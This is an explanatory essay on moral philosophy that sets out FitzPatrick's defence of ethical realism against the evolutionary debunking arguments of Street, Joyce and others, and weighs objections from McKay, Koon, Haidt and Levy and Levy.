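# FitzPatrick's defense of ethical realism against evolutionary debunking arguments

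## The evolutionary argument against objective moral truth

Natural selection presumably helped shape the feelings and habits of judgment that people bring to moral questions. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim that this history takes away our justification for our moral beliefs, at least if those beliefs concern truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. William FitzPatrick, a moral philosopher at the University of Rochester, disagrees. He defends what he calls a robust ethical realism, with a non-naturalist account of moral facts, and has written many papers against the debunkers. *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking of Ethical Realism*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2015, is the fullest statement of his case against the various forms of the argument.

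Ethical realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes, and that we can know some of them. Evaluative attitudes include desires, approval and disapproval, and judgments about what one ought to do. Realists can still accept that some moral facts depend on what a person values. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of Hitler, whose depravity depended on his values. Realists hold that, given those values, he was depraved no matter what stance we or he might take on the question. Non-naturalist realists think that moral facts do not reduce to the facts that the natural sciences describe. Naturalist realists think that they do, or at least that moral facts are natural facts of some kind, much as water is H2O.

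The debate also relies on the idea of an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, imagines someone who announces that the world's oceans hold exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish. You have no idea whether that is close. Then you learn that he took the figure from the US trade deficit for 2011. He could still be right by luck, but neither of you now has any reason to believe the figure.

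Debunkers want the evolutionary origin of moral belief to work in the same way. They cannot simply point to evolved moral beliefs that we know to be false, because anyone who could tell true moral beliefs from false ones could also correct for evolution's influence.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street directs her argument at realism about value in general, moral value included. FitzPatrick reconstructs it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, an entry he wrote himself, roughly as follows:

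1. Natural selection shaped the dispositions behind our evaluative judgments so deeply that the whole system of judgments is "thoroughly saturated with evolutionary influence", in Street's phrase.
2. Selection favored whichever dispositions led our ancestors to leave more descendants. Whether the resulting beliefs matched any independent moral truths made no difference.
3. If moral truths are independent of us in the way realists think, a match between those truths and our beliefs would therefore be a sheer coincidence.
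4. We have no good reason to think that this coincidence has happened. Once we know all this, we have a defeater for our moral beliefs, so long as we understand their truth as realists do.
5. Realism therefore leads to moral skepticism, the view that we have no moral knowledge. Since skepticism is implausible, we should give up realism.

The evidence for step 1 is partly a thought experiment. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason for doing something, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few offspring. People across cultures tend to judge that their own survival counts in favor of an act, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Street asks the reader to reverse each of these judgments and notice how odd the results look. She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to feel some pull toward helping those who have groomed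 or fed them.

Street thinks selection worked on basic tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels toward feeding its chicks, rather than on inherited sentences like "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies later influenced the judgments of creatures with language and the ability to reflect. Her argument depends on the claim that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways. Had we evolved more like lions, for example, we might think differently about males who kill other males' young. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and offers her whole argument conditionally. A loose correspondence in general content also leaves room for many particular judgments to have some other source.

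Street then asks the realist how the selective pressures on our values relate to the independent moral truths. If the realist says there is no relation, then selection has shaped our judgments without regard to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which may get there, but nobody should count on it. A realist will want to reply that rational reflection gives us a compass, and Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she thinks reflection can only test some evaluative judgments against others, so if evolution has contaminated all of them, the ones we use to test the rest are contaminated too.

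So the realist may prefer to assert a relation between natural selection and evaluative truth. The obvious candidate is tracking, the idea that ancestors who could perceive evaluative truths did better than those who could not, just as fast cheetahs did better than slow ones. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others, in particular one she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, the judgment that you should repay a favor does a job similar to that of the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface. It links a circumstance (someone helped you) to a response (you help back) that tended to help our ancestors leave more descendants.

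The adaptive link account does not rely on evaluative truth, so it posits less than the tracking account. It is also clearer. We can see why noticing a predator would help someone survive, but an irreducibly moral fact poses no such danger, so the realist needs to explain why noticing it would have helped. The adaptive link account even covers judgments that many of us now reject, such as the feeling that outsiders deserve worse treatment, which the tracking account cannot explain because there was no such truth to track.

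Street's argument could easily have led to skepticism about all value. She rejects that conclusion because she finds it far-fetched that most of our evaluative judgments are false, and because she thinks the problem comes from the realist's claim that evaluative truth is independent of our attitudes. She proposes instead that it depends on them. On one version of this view, which she sketches without defending it in detail, you have a reason to do something if your judgment that you have one would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state you reach by testing your judgments against each other until they cohere.

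On Street's view, evaluative truth depends on how your attitudes hold up under your own scrutiny, and evolution supplied many of the attitudes you began with. So it is no surprise that natural selection would have led you to believe, correctly, that breaking your bones is bad. People can still make mistakes. Someone who counts out-group membership as a reason for worse treatment is wrong if that judgment would not survive his own scrutiny. Street gives up realism to keep evaluative knowledge, including moral knowledge.

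Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, objects that Street calls skepticism implausible and unacceptable but never argues against it. Even if everything else in her paper works, she has shown only that either antirealism or skepticism is true. Berker seems right about what Street has proved, but his point does not help realists much, because they wanted to avoid both.

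### Joyce's argument, and two kinds of debunking

Richard Joyce argues for moral skepticism in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out his argument in two stages. First, evolution explains why people have concepts like fairness, justice and guilt, because using them helped our ancestors propagate their genes. Second, familiar psychology and sociology explain the particular beliefs that people form with those concepts. If this explanation is complete and includes no moral truths, then moral truths are superfluous. Similarly, we can explain why people believed in witches without supposing that witches existed, so we don't suppose it. Joyce concludes that we should be agnostic about moral truth and stop claiming moral knowledge.

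Joyce's conclusion is broader than Street's. She attacks only truths that are independent of our attitudes, while he leaves moral truths of any kind out of the explanation of our moral beliefs, unless they are identical to ordinary facts already in the causal history of those beliefs. FitzPatrick observes in his 2015 paper that Street could therefore face a coincidence problem of her own, if the truths she constructs out of our attitudes also play no part in explaining what we believe.

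FitzPatrick sorts debunking arguments by what evolution is supposed to explain. Capacity arguments concern the origin of the mental capacities we use in moral judgment. They hold that selection did not give us these capacities in order to detect independent moral truths, so we have reason to doubt that they can. Content arguments concern the origin of our beliefs about right and wrong. They require the stronger claim that evolution, alone or together with other causes that also don't track moral truth, accounts for the particular beliefs we hold. Street's main argument and Joyce's are both content arguments.

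There would be no chemists if human brains had not evolved, but as Shafer-Landau remarks, evolution did not push chemists toward particular beliefs about chemistry, so it gives no reason to doubt those beliefs. FitzPatrick thinks that capacity arguments raise no special problem for realism, for much the same reason. He adds that Street could not consistently rely on one anyway, because natural selection did not shape us to track her constructed truths any more than the realist's independent ones. The threat to realism comes from content arguments, and their force depends on how much of moral belief those morally blind causes explain.

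### Realists who grant the evolutionary premise

Several realists have answered "nearly all of it" and tried to show that this does no harm. David Copp, a naturalist, tried this in 2008. On his society-centered theory, moral truths rest on the standards in those moral codes that would enable a society to meet its basic needs, which are to continue existing, keep its members cooperating in reasonable harmony, and live at peace with its neighbors. On a standard account of how morality evolved, the capacity to follow norms spread because it promoted stable cooperation, and culture went on developing moral codes to the same end. Moral beliefs with that history will tend to concern what keeps a society stable, and will often be roughly right about it. If Copp is right about what moral truths are, evolution has therefore tended to move our moral beliefs closer to them.

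Street replied the same year by asking how Copp knows what the moral truths are. She argues that he finds his theory plausible because it fits his moral intuitions, which he admits are those of an evolved creature. His theory's agreement with our evolved beliefs is unsurprising, since the same forces produced both. Things would be different, she says, if God gave us a separate list of moral truths to check our beliefs against. She had made a version of this argument in 2006 against naturalist realists generally, saying that we can work out which natural facts are the moral ones only by relying on the evaluative judgments we already have.

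She also concluded that Copp's view is not realist "in the sense targeted by the Darwinian Dilemma", as quoted by the forum commenter angra mainyu. A realist of FitzPatrick's kind might therefore gain little even if Copp's reply succeeded. FitzPatrick still accepts a version of Copp's idea, since he expects that, given the social pressures on our ancestors, evolution pushed us in the right direction a fair amount of the time. But he treats this as a secondary point that helps ease the worry that whatever influence evolution has had must be crippling.

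Non-naturalists need a different reply, since they do not think moral truths are facts about what societies need. Their usual reply relies on an error that Berker finds in Street's treatment of tracking. Street infers that if evolution pushed our judgments toward the truth, it did so *because* grasping the truth was advantageous. This does not follow, because two things can go together when something else is responsible for both, as when a drop in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm.

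A third-factor reply identifies a factor that made a moral judgment advantageous for our ancestors to hold and that also makes the judgment true. Robert Nozick suggested the idea in 1981. In his example, helping your children increases your genetic contribution to later generations, and the fact that it helps them also makes it ethical. David Enoch (2011) supposes that survival and reproduction are good. On that assumption, selection for beliefs that promote them also gave us largely accurate moral dispositions, without tracking moral truth. Erik Wielenberg (2010) also offers a third-factor reply.

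One of FitzPatrick's objections is that Enoch's talk of what evolution aims at oversimplifies the biology. A more serious one is that Enoch's story needs the premise that survival is good, which he can only get from a moral intuition that, on his own account, came from causes insensitive to moral facts. Street makes the same complaint against Copp. This objection may not be decisive. In *Debunking Morality*, Moon compares the debate with a parallel one in the philosophy of religion and argues that realists can appeal to some of their moral beliefs at this point without begging the question.

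FitzPatrick's remaining objection would stand even if Moon were right, and it looks harder to answer. On a third-factor account, nobody has ever come to believe that cruelty is wrong through any contact with the fact that it is wrong. Our moral beliefs are accurate only because what evolution favored happens to coincide with what is good. Such a belief could perhaps still be justified, but it is much less clear that it could be knowledge, or that the person who holds it understands anything about morality. In *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* (2014), Locke similarly calls it unacceptable in principle to reply that selection produced reliable moral dispositions without selecting them *for* their reliability.

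Enoch and Wielenberg concede that evolution heavily influenced our moral beliefs, and also that moral facts played no role at any point in forming them. Some non-naturalists feel they must concede the second point because, on their view, moral facts cause nothing, and Street includes the same assumption in her definition of non-naturalism. FitzPatrick is a non-naturalist himself, but he thinks this concession is a mistake and that realism "probably cannot be salvaged" by anyone who makes it. Such a realist has to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral facts after agreeing that the facts did not influence the beliefs, and any explanation will rely on luck at some point.

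FitzPatrick also thinks that realists have no good reason to concede that causes that operate independently of moral truth fully explain our moral beliefs. Street's reply to Copp works only against someone who already accepts that evolution has heavily shaped those beliefs across the board, and Joyce's comparison with witches works only if their non-moral history is complete. FitzPatrick argues that the science does not establish such a complete explanation, and that many of our moral beliefs may instead come from people having grasped the reasons why acts are right or wrong.

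## FitzPatrick's case that evolution does not explain all moral belief

We usually explain a person's mathematical belief by giving her reasons for it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, FitzPatrick uses the example of someone who believes that there is at least one prime number between 5,000 and 10,000. If she has followed a proof that for every whole number n greater than 1 there is a prime between n and 2n, we know why she believes it, and nobody asks which selection pressures produced the belief. We also explain beliefs in philosophy and physics by the person's reasons, even when we think those reasons are bad.

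The reasons people give for a belief are sometimes not why they hold it. If a hypnotist plants a belief in someone, she may sincerely offer reasons that she made up afterwards. FitzPatrick thinks such cases are exceptions, and that people are capable of autonomous reflection, meaning thought that follows the standards of its own subject and owes little to specific evolved tendencies. Algebraic topology and twelve-tone music are hard to explain otherwise. A debunker who denied that humans can think like this would undermine evolutionary biology too, and with it the debunking argument. The debunker therefore needs some reason to treat morality differently.

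FitzPatrick allows that evolved feelings, rather than this capacity, produce some moral beliefs, and that feeling and reflection can lead to the same belief. For example, selection presumably favored parents who felt bound to look after their children. But parents may also see that they have good reasons to do so, reasons that ought to move even a parent who lacked the feeling.

### The Taliban example

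FitzPatrick (2015) discusses our belief that the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong, in a passage that McKay quotes at length in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (2023). Asked why it is wrong, we would say that it is cruel, demeaning and sexist, that it violates the girls' rights and dignity, and that it deprives them of central human goods on arbitrary grounds. We offer these as features that make the treatment wrong, against a background view of what it is for people to live and act well.

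FitzPatrick thinks we are plausibly getting things right in a case like this. The features make the practices wrong, and a morally competent person judges them wrong because she recognizes this. In his words, "we believe the Talibanic practices to be wrong because they are wrong".

A skeptic could accept nearly all of this, including that we condemn the Taliban because we *take* cruelty to make acts wrong, but add that we would do so whether or not it did. FitzPatrick thinks we condemn cruelty because we have grasped that it makes acts wrong, so his explanation includes a moral fact that the skeptic's leaves out. If he is right, it is no coincidence that the belief matches the fact.

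FitzPatrick does not need every moral belief to come from the believer's own grasp of the reasons for it. A person might know only from a trustworthy friend that an act is wrong, though someone earlier in the chain must have known the reasons. Other beliefs have mixed origins, as when a person grasps some real reasons but something then distorts her thinking.

### The charge of begging the question

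Practically every justified belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. McKay, following the philosopher Guy Kahane, gives the example of believing that you are sitting at a red table. You believe it partly because the lights are on, and they would be on whatever color the table was. The belief is still justified, because the table's color affected it too. In the same way, evolution could have greatly influenced a moral belief without making it unjustified, as long as moral facts influenced it too. Content arguments therefore need the strong premise that morally blind causes kept moral facts from guiding our beliefs.

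FitzPatrick thinks the science supports this premise only with the help of philosophical assumptions that no realist would accept. The argument is supposed to show that realism leads to skepticism, so it cannot start by assuming that realism is false and must allow that there may be independent moral truths. If there are, people who have reflected on morality have plausibly grasped some of them, and those truths help explain what they believe. Evidence that we have evolved moral tendencies does not show that nobody has ever recognized a wrong-making feature, so anyone who infers from it that evolution pervasively influences moral belief has assumed that nobody has.

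FitzPatrick compares Street's point about contaminated reflection to using some rotten apples to judge others, but says her argument works only if we already know that all the apples are rotten. McKay answers that reflection has to start from evolved intuitions. Street also argues that a capacity to grasp independent moral truths would have to be as specialized as the eye, and so too sophisticated to arise as a by-product of something else. FitzPatrick thinks we grasp moral truths with our general ability to reason critically and an evolved ability to form and use normative concepts, so we don't need a special capacity.

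FitzPatrick makes the same charge against Joyce. A history of our moral beliefs that leaves out moral truths is complete only if no moral belief ever came from grasping one, which realists deny. They can accept such a history as partial. Showing that our moral concepts evolved doesn't help Joyce much either. Perhaps early humans acquired a crude concept of fairness for reasons unrelated to moral truth, but people have refined it since, and we can use the refined concept to argue that race-based voting laws are unfair. Anyone who doubts that conclusion should look for a mistake in the argument.

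Pointing out that an argument begs the question protects a view only if we don't already have other good reasons to reject it. A believer in witches could correctly object that the usual history of witch beliefs is complete only if nobody has ever met a witch, but we would still have plenty of other grounds for thinking that there are no witches. FitzPatrick accepts that his defense has this limit. He says that his explanation of moral belief is an open possibility unless realism has already failed for other reasons.

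FitzPatrick's explanation assumes realism, because a moral fact can explain why we condemn the Taliban only if there is such a fact. This would be a serious flaw if he were using the example to persuade Joyce of realism, but he only needs it to show that a realist can reasonably reject the debunker's premise.

In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair agrees that the debunker bears the burden of proof, and examines what each side may assume. Joyce asks you to imagine discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. You should then stop trusting that belief. To match his claim about moral concepts, Joyce also describes a pill that makes you form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while random triggers around you determine which ones.

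Sinclair replies that these examples work only because we already know that Napoleon was a man who had nothing to do with the pills. If a pill gave you beliefs about X and you had no idea what X was, you could not rule out that facts about X had shaped those beliefs, since X might be the pill's composition. So debunkers, too, must assume something about moral truth before they can conclude that it plays no part in our moral beliefs.

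Sinclair thinks moral realists may assume some moral truths when explaining how we know about morality, just as we assume some facts about material objects when explaining how we perceive them. Nobody can explain how we know about boulders without assuming that there are material objects and that we have sense organs in contact with them. We rely on some of our beliefs about objects to work out how perception functions, then use what we learn to correct others. But if a friend says she can communicate with ghosts, we should not let her explain how by first assuming that a particular ghost lives in the attic. Sinclair considers several reasons for treating morality more like ghosts, and finds that the ones with any force rest on separate arguments for moral skepticism, such as the extent of moral disagreement. If those arguments succeed, the debunker hardly needs to appeal to evolution.

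The charge of begging the question succeeds as a defense, but it gives someone undecided about realism no reason to accept it. FitzPatrick adds that even antirealists have little reason to believe in pervasive evolutionary influence, because moral judgments vary so much that people must often have used their evolved faculties in new ways. This is a good point against Street, but it has less force against Joyce, who could say that people invented their new moral ideas rather than discovering them.

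### How a non-natural fact could explain a belief

FitzPatrick discusses a 2009 argument by Matt Bedke that does not mention evolution. It assumes that beliefs are physical states, that physical events have sufficient physical causes (known as causal closure), and that earlier events determine later ones. Together these assumptions imply that earlier physical events settled every moral belief anyone has ever had. If moral facts are non-natural and cause nothing, they did not influence those beliefs, and it would be an implausibly lucky coincidence if our beliefs matched the facts.

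Doubts about evolutionary psychology do not help against Bedke's argument. FitzPatrick notes that Bedke targets only non-naturalists who rely on intuition and hold that moral facts have no causal power. FitzPatrick rejects that view of moral facts, so he needs to explain how a non-natural fact can affect what anyone believes.

Part of an answer comes from his view of what is non-natural about morality. In *Representing Ethical Reality* (2018), FitzPatrick holds that if an action will kill many people and save none, those natural facts ground the reason to avoid it. The non-natural element is the fact *that* they ground such a reason. He calls this a "normative metafact" and thinks nobody can account for it in purely naturalistic terms. This is his reply to critics, who often suppose that non-naturalists add a mysterious extra property to an act. Allan Gibbard calls such a property "exnat",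 and it is unclear why anyone deciding what to do should care whether an act has it. FitzPatrick posits no such property, and in *Ethical Realism* (2022) he likewise counts the victims' suffering as part of what makes human trafficking wrong.

Suffering can cause people to form beliefs. In Sinclair's example, we judge that Jones's act of torture is wrong, partly because it causes unwanted agony. We can explain that judgment by citing the agony, without mentioning wrongness. But if the agony makes the act wrong, then an act that was not wrong would not have caused it, and we would not have made the judgment. Our belief therefore tracks the act's wrongness, because it tracks the agony that the wrongness depends on.

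However, two people can both know that an act causes agony while only one of them sees this as a reason against it. A debunker will explain the difference by evolved sympathy or upbringing. FitzPatrick says that the one who objects has grasped the metafact that the agony counts against the act. Since both people know about the agony, it alone cannot explain why only one of them grasps this. This still leaves unexplained how a fact of this peculiar kind could affect anyone's thinking.

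He can point to mathematics again. Prime numbers do not physically affect anyone's brain, yet we explain a mathematician's belief by the proof she understood. If causal closure ruled out such explanations, it would threaten mathematical knowledge too. This reply is reasonable, but FitzPatrick is not in the best position to make it. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, also non-naturalists, think moral truths are like mathematical ones in that they carry no commitments about what the world contains. FitzPatrick wants moral facts to be part of the world, so it is fair to ask what they do there. He has also suggested that nature itself might include irreducibly evaluative facts, in which case a realist could hold the same view and call himself a naturalist. That would not answer Bedke, whose argument concerns physical causes. FitzPatrick grants that debunkers raise some good challenges for realists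 who are still working out how we get moral knowledge, and Bedke's looks like the most difficult.

### Do the reasons come afterwards?

The Taliban example misdescribes how most of us think if people mostly invent their moral reasons after the fact, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001. On his account, emotional reactions cause our moral judgments, and we then produce justifications without realizing where the judgments came from. For instance, someone with a gut feeling that abortion is bad comes to believe that life begins at conception.

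Haidt relies partly on a study he and his colleagues published in 1993 about acts that offend people but harm nobody. The researchers gave Brazilians and Americans of different socio-economic status scenarios such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, describe another scenario, in which someone has sex with a store-bought chicken before cooking and eating it. Brazilians classified the act in this scenario as immoral, while Americans found it off-putting but merely unconventional. Haidt emphasizes that people's emotional reactions were good predictors of whether they judged an act wrong, and that their views about its harmfulness were not.

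Haidt found that people's judgments lined up with their emotions and not with their beliefs about harm. FitzPatrick replies that this shows people were rationalizing only if harm is the only thing that can make an act wrong, which many people don't believe. They may think that cleaning a toilet with the flag is wrong because it is disrespectful, even if nobody gets hurt. Their judgments would then fit the pattern Haidt found. The correlation does not show whether the thought about disrespect came before or after the emotion, so FitzPatrick has offered a plausible alternative without showing that it is correct. This alternative also fits the flag case better than the chicken case.

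He adds that a quick judgment may draw on earlier reflection, much as a chess master sees the best move before being able to say why. Haidt himself allows that people sometimes reason their way to moral judgments, with philosophers as likely examples.

FitzPatrick accepts that people sometimes rationalize. He thinks people who condemned interracial marriage were doing this, because their justifications kept failing under scrutiny and racial prejudice is a plausible alternative explanation. He does not think the belief that people of all races are morally equal is a rationalization. It is also hard to see how evolution could have distorted someone's reasoning into the conclusion that we should impoverish ourselves to help distant strangers, or stop having children.

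### How good is the evolutionary story?

In a 2015 article in *Analysis*, Andreas Mogensen accused debunkers of confusing two kinds of biological explanation. An ultimate explanation of bird migration describes why migrating helped the birds' ancestors, while a proximate one describes how birds today know when to leave and where to go. Even if moral truth played no role in our ancestors' survival, it might still play a role in how we form moral beliefs now. Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, agree that ultimate explanations do not entail anything about proximate ones, but they think they can provide evidence, because we inherit our belief-forming mechanisms from our ancestors. FitzPatrick replied to Mogensen in 2016 in *Misidentifying the Evolutionary Debunker's Error*. As the title indicates, he thinks debunkers do make a mistake but that Mogensen has picked out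 the wrong one. In his other work, he locates the mistake in their premise of pervasive influence.

If the evolutionary past is evidence about how we think today, it matters how well we know that past. Levy and Levy (2020) find both Joyce's and Street's hypotheses weak. Joyce supposes that moral judgment evolved to protect us from short-term temptation. On his account, the benefits of cooperating come later than those of cheating, so people who felt morally bound to cooperate did better. But someone who must store food for the winter faces the same kind of temptation. By Joyce's reasoning, evolution should also have produced special convictions about prudence and about what the evidence supports. That result would be a problem for Joyce, because if evolution debunks our beliefs about evidence, it also debunks his own argument.

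Joyce also cites the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that all children learn early to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Turiel and his students found that American children could do this at around three. Later researchers found that people in different cultures differ in which rules they treat as moral, and in some studies the distinction did not appear until the late teens. Brain-imaging studies have not found a region that is active in all moral judgments and only in them. This is some evidence against a dedicated moral faculty, though evolution could have put existing mechanisms to a new use.

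Levy and Levy suspect that Street has picked convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, or that we should protect the interests of future generations, and it's unclear how either belief would have helped anyone reproduce. The belief that contraception is wrong would presumably increase reproduction, yet it is far from universal. Street can answer that culture and reflection have led us away from our basic evolved tendencies, but she then needs good evidence for those tendencies.

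The biological models Street mentions explain less about moral belief than one might expect. Kin selection favors helping a relative when rB − C > 0, where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely related they are. For a parent and child, r is one half, so if a sacrifice costs the parent 3 units of reproductive success and gains the child 5, selection works against it (2.5 − 3 is negative). So the theory does not always predict devotion to one's family. It also predicts behavior, whereas Street needs to explain what people believe.

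Attitudes toward slavery, women and gay people have also changed within centuries or even decades, which is much too fast for natural selection. Levy and Levy report that most scientists and philosophers who work on the question think the content of moral norms comes mainly from culture, with biology playing a minor role.

Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, would not be troubled by this. She regards the particular evolutionary claim as "replaceable" because something very much like it may be true, and she asks what would follow if it were. This is a sensible way to study the argument, but Levy and Levy point out that debunking arguments attracted so much attention because they seemed to have scientific support, which a merely possible story does not provide.

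Instead of natural selection, a debunker could appeal to cultural evolution, in which beliefs and customs spread by social learning. She would then have to show that this process does not track moral truth. Levy and Levy doubt that she can assume this, since social learning has helped people discover a great deal in science and mathematics. But experiments can correct scientific mistakes, and it is less clear what would correct a whole society's moral mistakes. FitzPatrick would have to answer that people can correct them by reflecting on reasons.

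## Whether moral reasoning can escape its evolved starting points

FitzPatrick thinks that reflection can correct both our evolved feelings and the mistakes of our culture. For this to work, humans need a mental capacity that can discover moral truths, and natural selection presumably did not give us one for that purpose.

Street thinks a capacity to grasp independent moral truths would be too specialized to have arisen as a by-product of anything else, while FitzPatrick thinks general reasoning and normative concepts are enough to grasp them.

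FitzPatrick defends this answer by comparing morality with other subjects. People have worked out quantum field theory and the topology of higher-dimensional spaces by training minds that evolved among hunter-gatherers and by developing methods of inquiry. People also have no special organ for detecting truths about metaphysical necessity, such as whether water had to be H2O, so if Street's argument worked in the case of morality, it would work in the case of metaphysics too.

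In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (2021), Justis Koon, who defends debunking, gives a general reason to doubt that evolved capacities will succeed at new tasks. A thing made for one job usually fails at most others. The heart pumps blood and also keeps a rhythm, but it cannot do arithmetic. In Koon's main example, a physicist gives Pete a clicking box and tells him it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns that the box was designed as a metronome and that the manufacturer discarded it because it kept bad time. Pete should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he still doesn't know what these fields are.

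Koon thinks we are in Pete's position if our moral sense evolved to promote cooperation. He uses the example to reply to Vavova, who argues that debunkers cannot show that our moral beliefs are unreliable without assuming something about what morality is like. Pete has no reason to give much weight to the possibility that the fields have something to do with clicking, but he doesn't assume that it is false.

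The example works well against a specialized moral sense but less well against general reasoning, which has already succeeded at many tasks that played no part in its evolution. Koon concedes that debunking might not work if a completely domain-neutral mechanism produced our moral beliefs and selection had never shaped them. FitzPatrick claims less than this, since he accepts that evolved feelings produce some moral beliefs.

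Koon also points out that we can check whether some by-products of evolution are reliable. Reading is too recent to be an adaptation, but you can test it by writing a message, asking a friend to read it aloud, and hearing whether the words match. He thinks nothing similar could confirm our moral beliefs. This is a real difference between moral reasoning and reading, though much of metaphysics lacks such a test too.

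### Is the capacity argument the stronger one?

FitzPatrick regards capacity arguments as the lesser threat. Jimmy Alfonso Licon (2019) takes the opposite view in his University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *Some Epistemological and Practical Challenges to Moral Realism*, and summarizes it for general readers in The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*. He argues that realists can respond to a content argument by looking for a few beliefs that evolution did not shape. But if evolution gave us the whole practice of thinking of acts as required or forbidden, every moral belief has the same problem.

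A capacity argument also requires less evidence. The debunker needs to know only that it was useful to think of norms as binding regardless of what one wants, not which moral tendencies evolved. Many of the doubts about Street's evolutionary hypotheses would then no longer matter.

Licon treats Joyce as the leading proponent of the capacity argument, whereas FitzPatrick counts Joyce's argument as a content argument because it also covers how we came to hold particular beliefs. FitzPatrick seems right that the origin of moral concepts is not enough by itself to debunk moral beliefs. In his 2015 paper he compares moral concepts with the concept of God. Someone who believes in God because the universe seems finely tuned for life needn't give up that belief on learning that early humans believed in gods for unrelated reasons. That history doesn't show that the concept is a bad one, though it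 may be. Licon also directs his argument at realists who think moral facts cause and explain nothing, and FitzPatrick isn't one of them.

### The autonomy assumption

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, FitzPatrick calls his claim that people are capable of autonomous reflection, "to greater or lesser degrees", the autonomy assumption. He does not claim that people always use this capacity. The assumption is also compatible with evolved motives. For example, a musician may compose to impress a potential mate, but that motive does not determine which notes the musician writes.

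FitzPatrick argues that we can apply moral reasoning to our evolved tendencies. If we learn that evolution disposes us to favor our own group, we can decide that this favoritism is unwarranted and adopt a more egalitarian view. Similarly, we may instantly trust a man because of his face and later realize that he is untrustworthy.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, FitzPatrick criticizes the biologist E. O. Wilson for suggesting that "genetic algorithms" underlie moral and theological reflection while assuming his own reasoning about biology and morality is free of them. FitzPatrick sees no obvious boundary between the two kinds of thinking.

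But his two examples differ in an important way. The scoundrel's behavior gives us evidence that we misjudged his face. When we decide that favoring our group is unwarranted, we rely on another moral judgment, perhaps that outsiders matter just as much, and a debunker will ask where that judgment came from.

### Bad data

Street worried that reflection is contaminated because we can only test some evaluative judgments against others. Karl Schafer put the point more sharply in 2010, writing that higher-level reasoning won't help much if the materials it works on are largely wrong. FitzPatrick agrees with Schafer, but denies that our materials are largely wrong.

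McKay develops the objection specifically against FitzPatrick. He accepts that reflection does much to shape our moral beliefs, but argues that you cannot begin to reflect on whether an act is wrong without some idea of what makes acts wrong. If you got that idea from earlier reflection, the earlier reflection needed a starting point too. To avoid an infinite regress, reflection must eventually rest on prior dispositions to form concepts such as good and guilty and to apply them to particular acts and people. Debunkers say that evolution shaped these dispositions independently of moral truth.

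McKay imagines a scientist whose incompetent assistants give him inaccurate data. One of them tells him not to worry, because a philosopher has written an essay showing that rational reflection can overcome distortions in our most basic beliefs. But the scientist can't fix the data by thinking carefully about it. He might correct some of it with knowledge he acquired elsewhere, but McKay thinks we have no such outside knowledge in morality.

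How much reflection can correct depends on the kind of errors in the data. If the assistants made scattered mistakes, the scientist could find some of them by looking for readings that conflict with the rest, but if they all used the same faulty thermometer, the readings could agree perfectly and still be wrong. FitzPatrick cites Enoch's similar point that if our normative beliefs start out not too far off, we can get closer to the truth by removing inconsistencies and arbitrary distinctions. McKay's argument requires our moral intuitions to be more like the readings from the faulty thermometer.

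FitzPatrick replies that this sort of objection begs the question, because it assumes that our moral beliefs are mostly garbage. McKay responds that the objection assumes only that the inputs to reflection are likely to be misleading, whereas FitzPatrick's view is about the outputs. This isn't quite fair to FitzPatrick, who also disputes the claim about the inputs. In his reply to Schafer, he says that many of our moral intuitions "may instead spring from more recent encounters with value".

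FitzPatrick then has to explain what an encounter with value is. According to McKay, his answer seems to be that we encounter moral properties in emotionally laden experience. For example, a person might learn what is bad about humiliation by suffering it. McKay objects that if anything in us is part of our evolutionary heritage, our emotional dispositions are. FitzPatrick says the right kind of emotional development and training can improve them. McKay asks how we could know which kind is right without relying on moral intuition again.

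FitzPatrick also says that we judge acts against a background view of moral excellence. McKay replies that if that view came from earlier reflection, it cannot explain how moral reflection gets started. McKay finds it plausible that we could correct our intuitions later, as physics has corrected many people's ideas about motion, but the beliefs we would use to correct them depend on those same intuitions. We could move some distance from our evolved starting points without becoming independent of them, and that won't be enough if the starting points are radically misleading.

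McKay is right that FitzPatrick has not identified a starting point free of evolutionary influence, but FitzPatrick may not need one. Evolution gave us fear, yet people can learn from experience what is dangerous. If emotions can also help people notice what is good or bad, their evolutionary origin doesn't make them useless. However, we learn from injuries which fears were justified, and FitzPatrick doesn't say how we could learn which moral emotions are justified.

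McKay thanks FitzPatrick for his input on the paper, so FitzPatrick has probably seen at least part of the argument. FitzPatrick's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2025, lists McKay's paper among the discussions of debunking. But in its section on general debunking arguments, he restates his reply to Street and does not address McKay's rejoinders.

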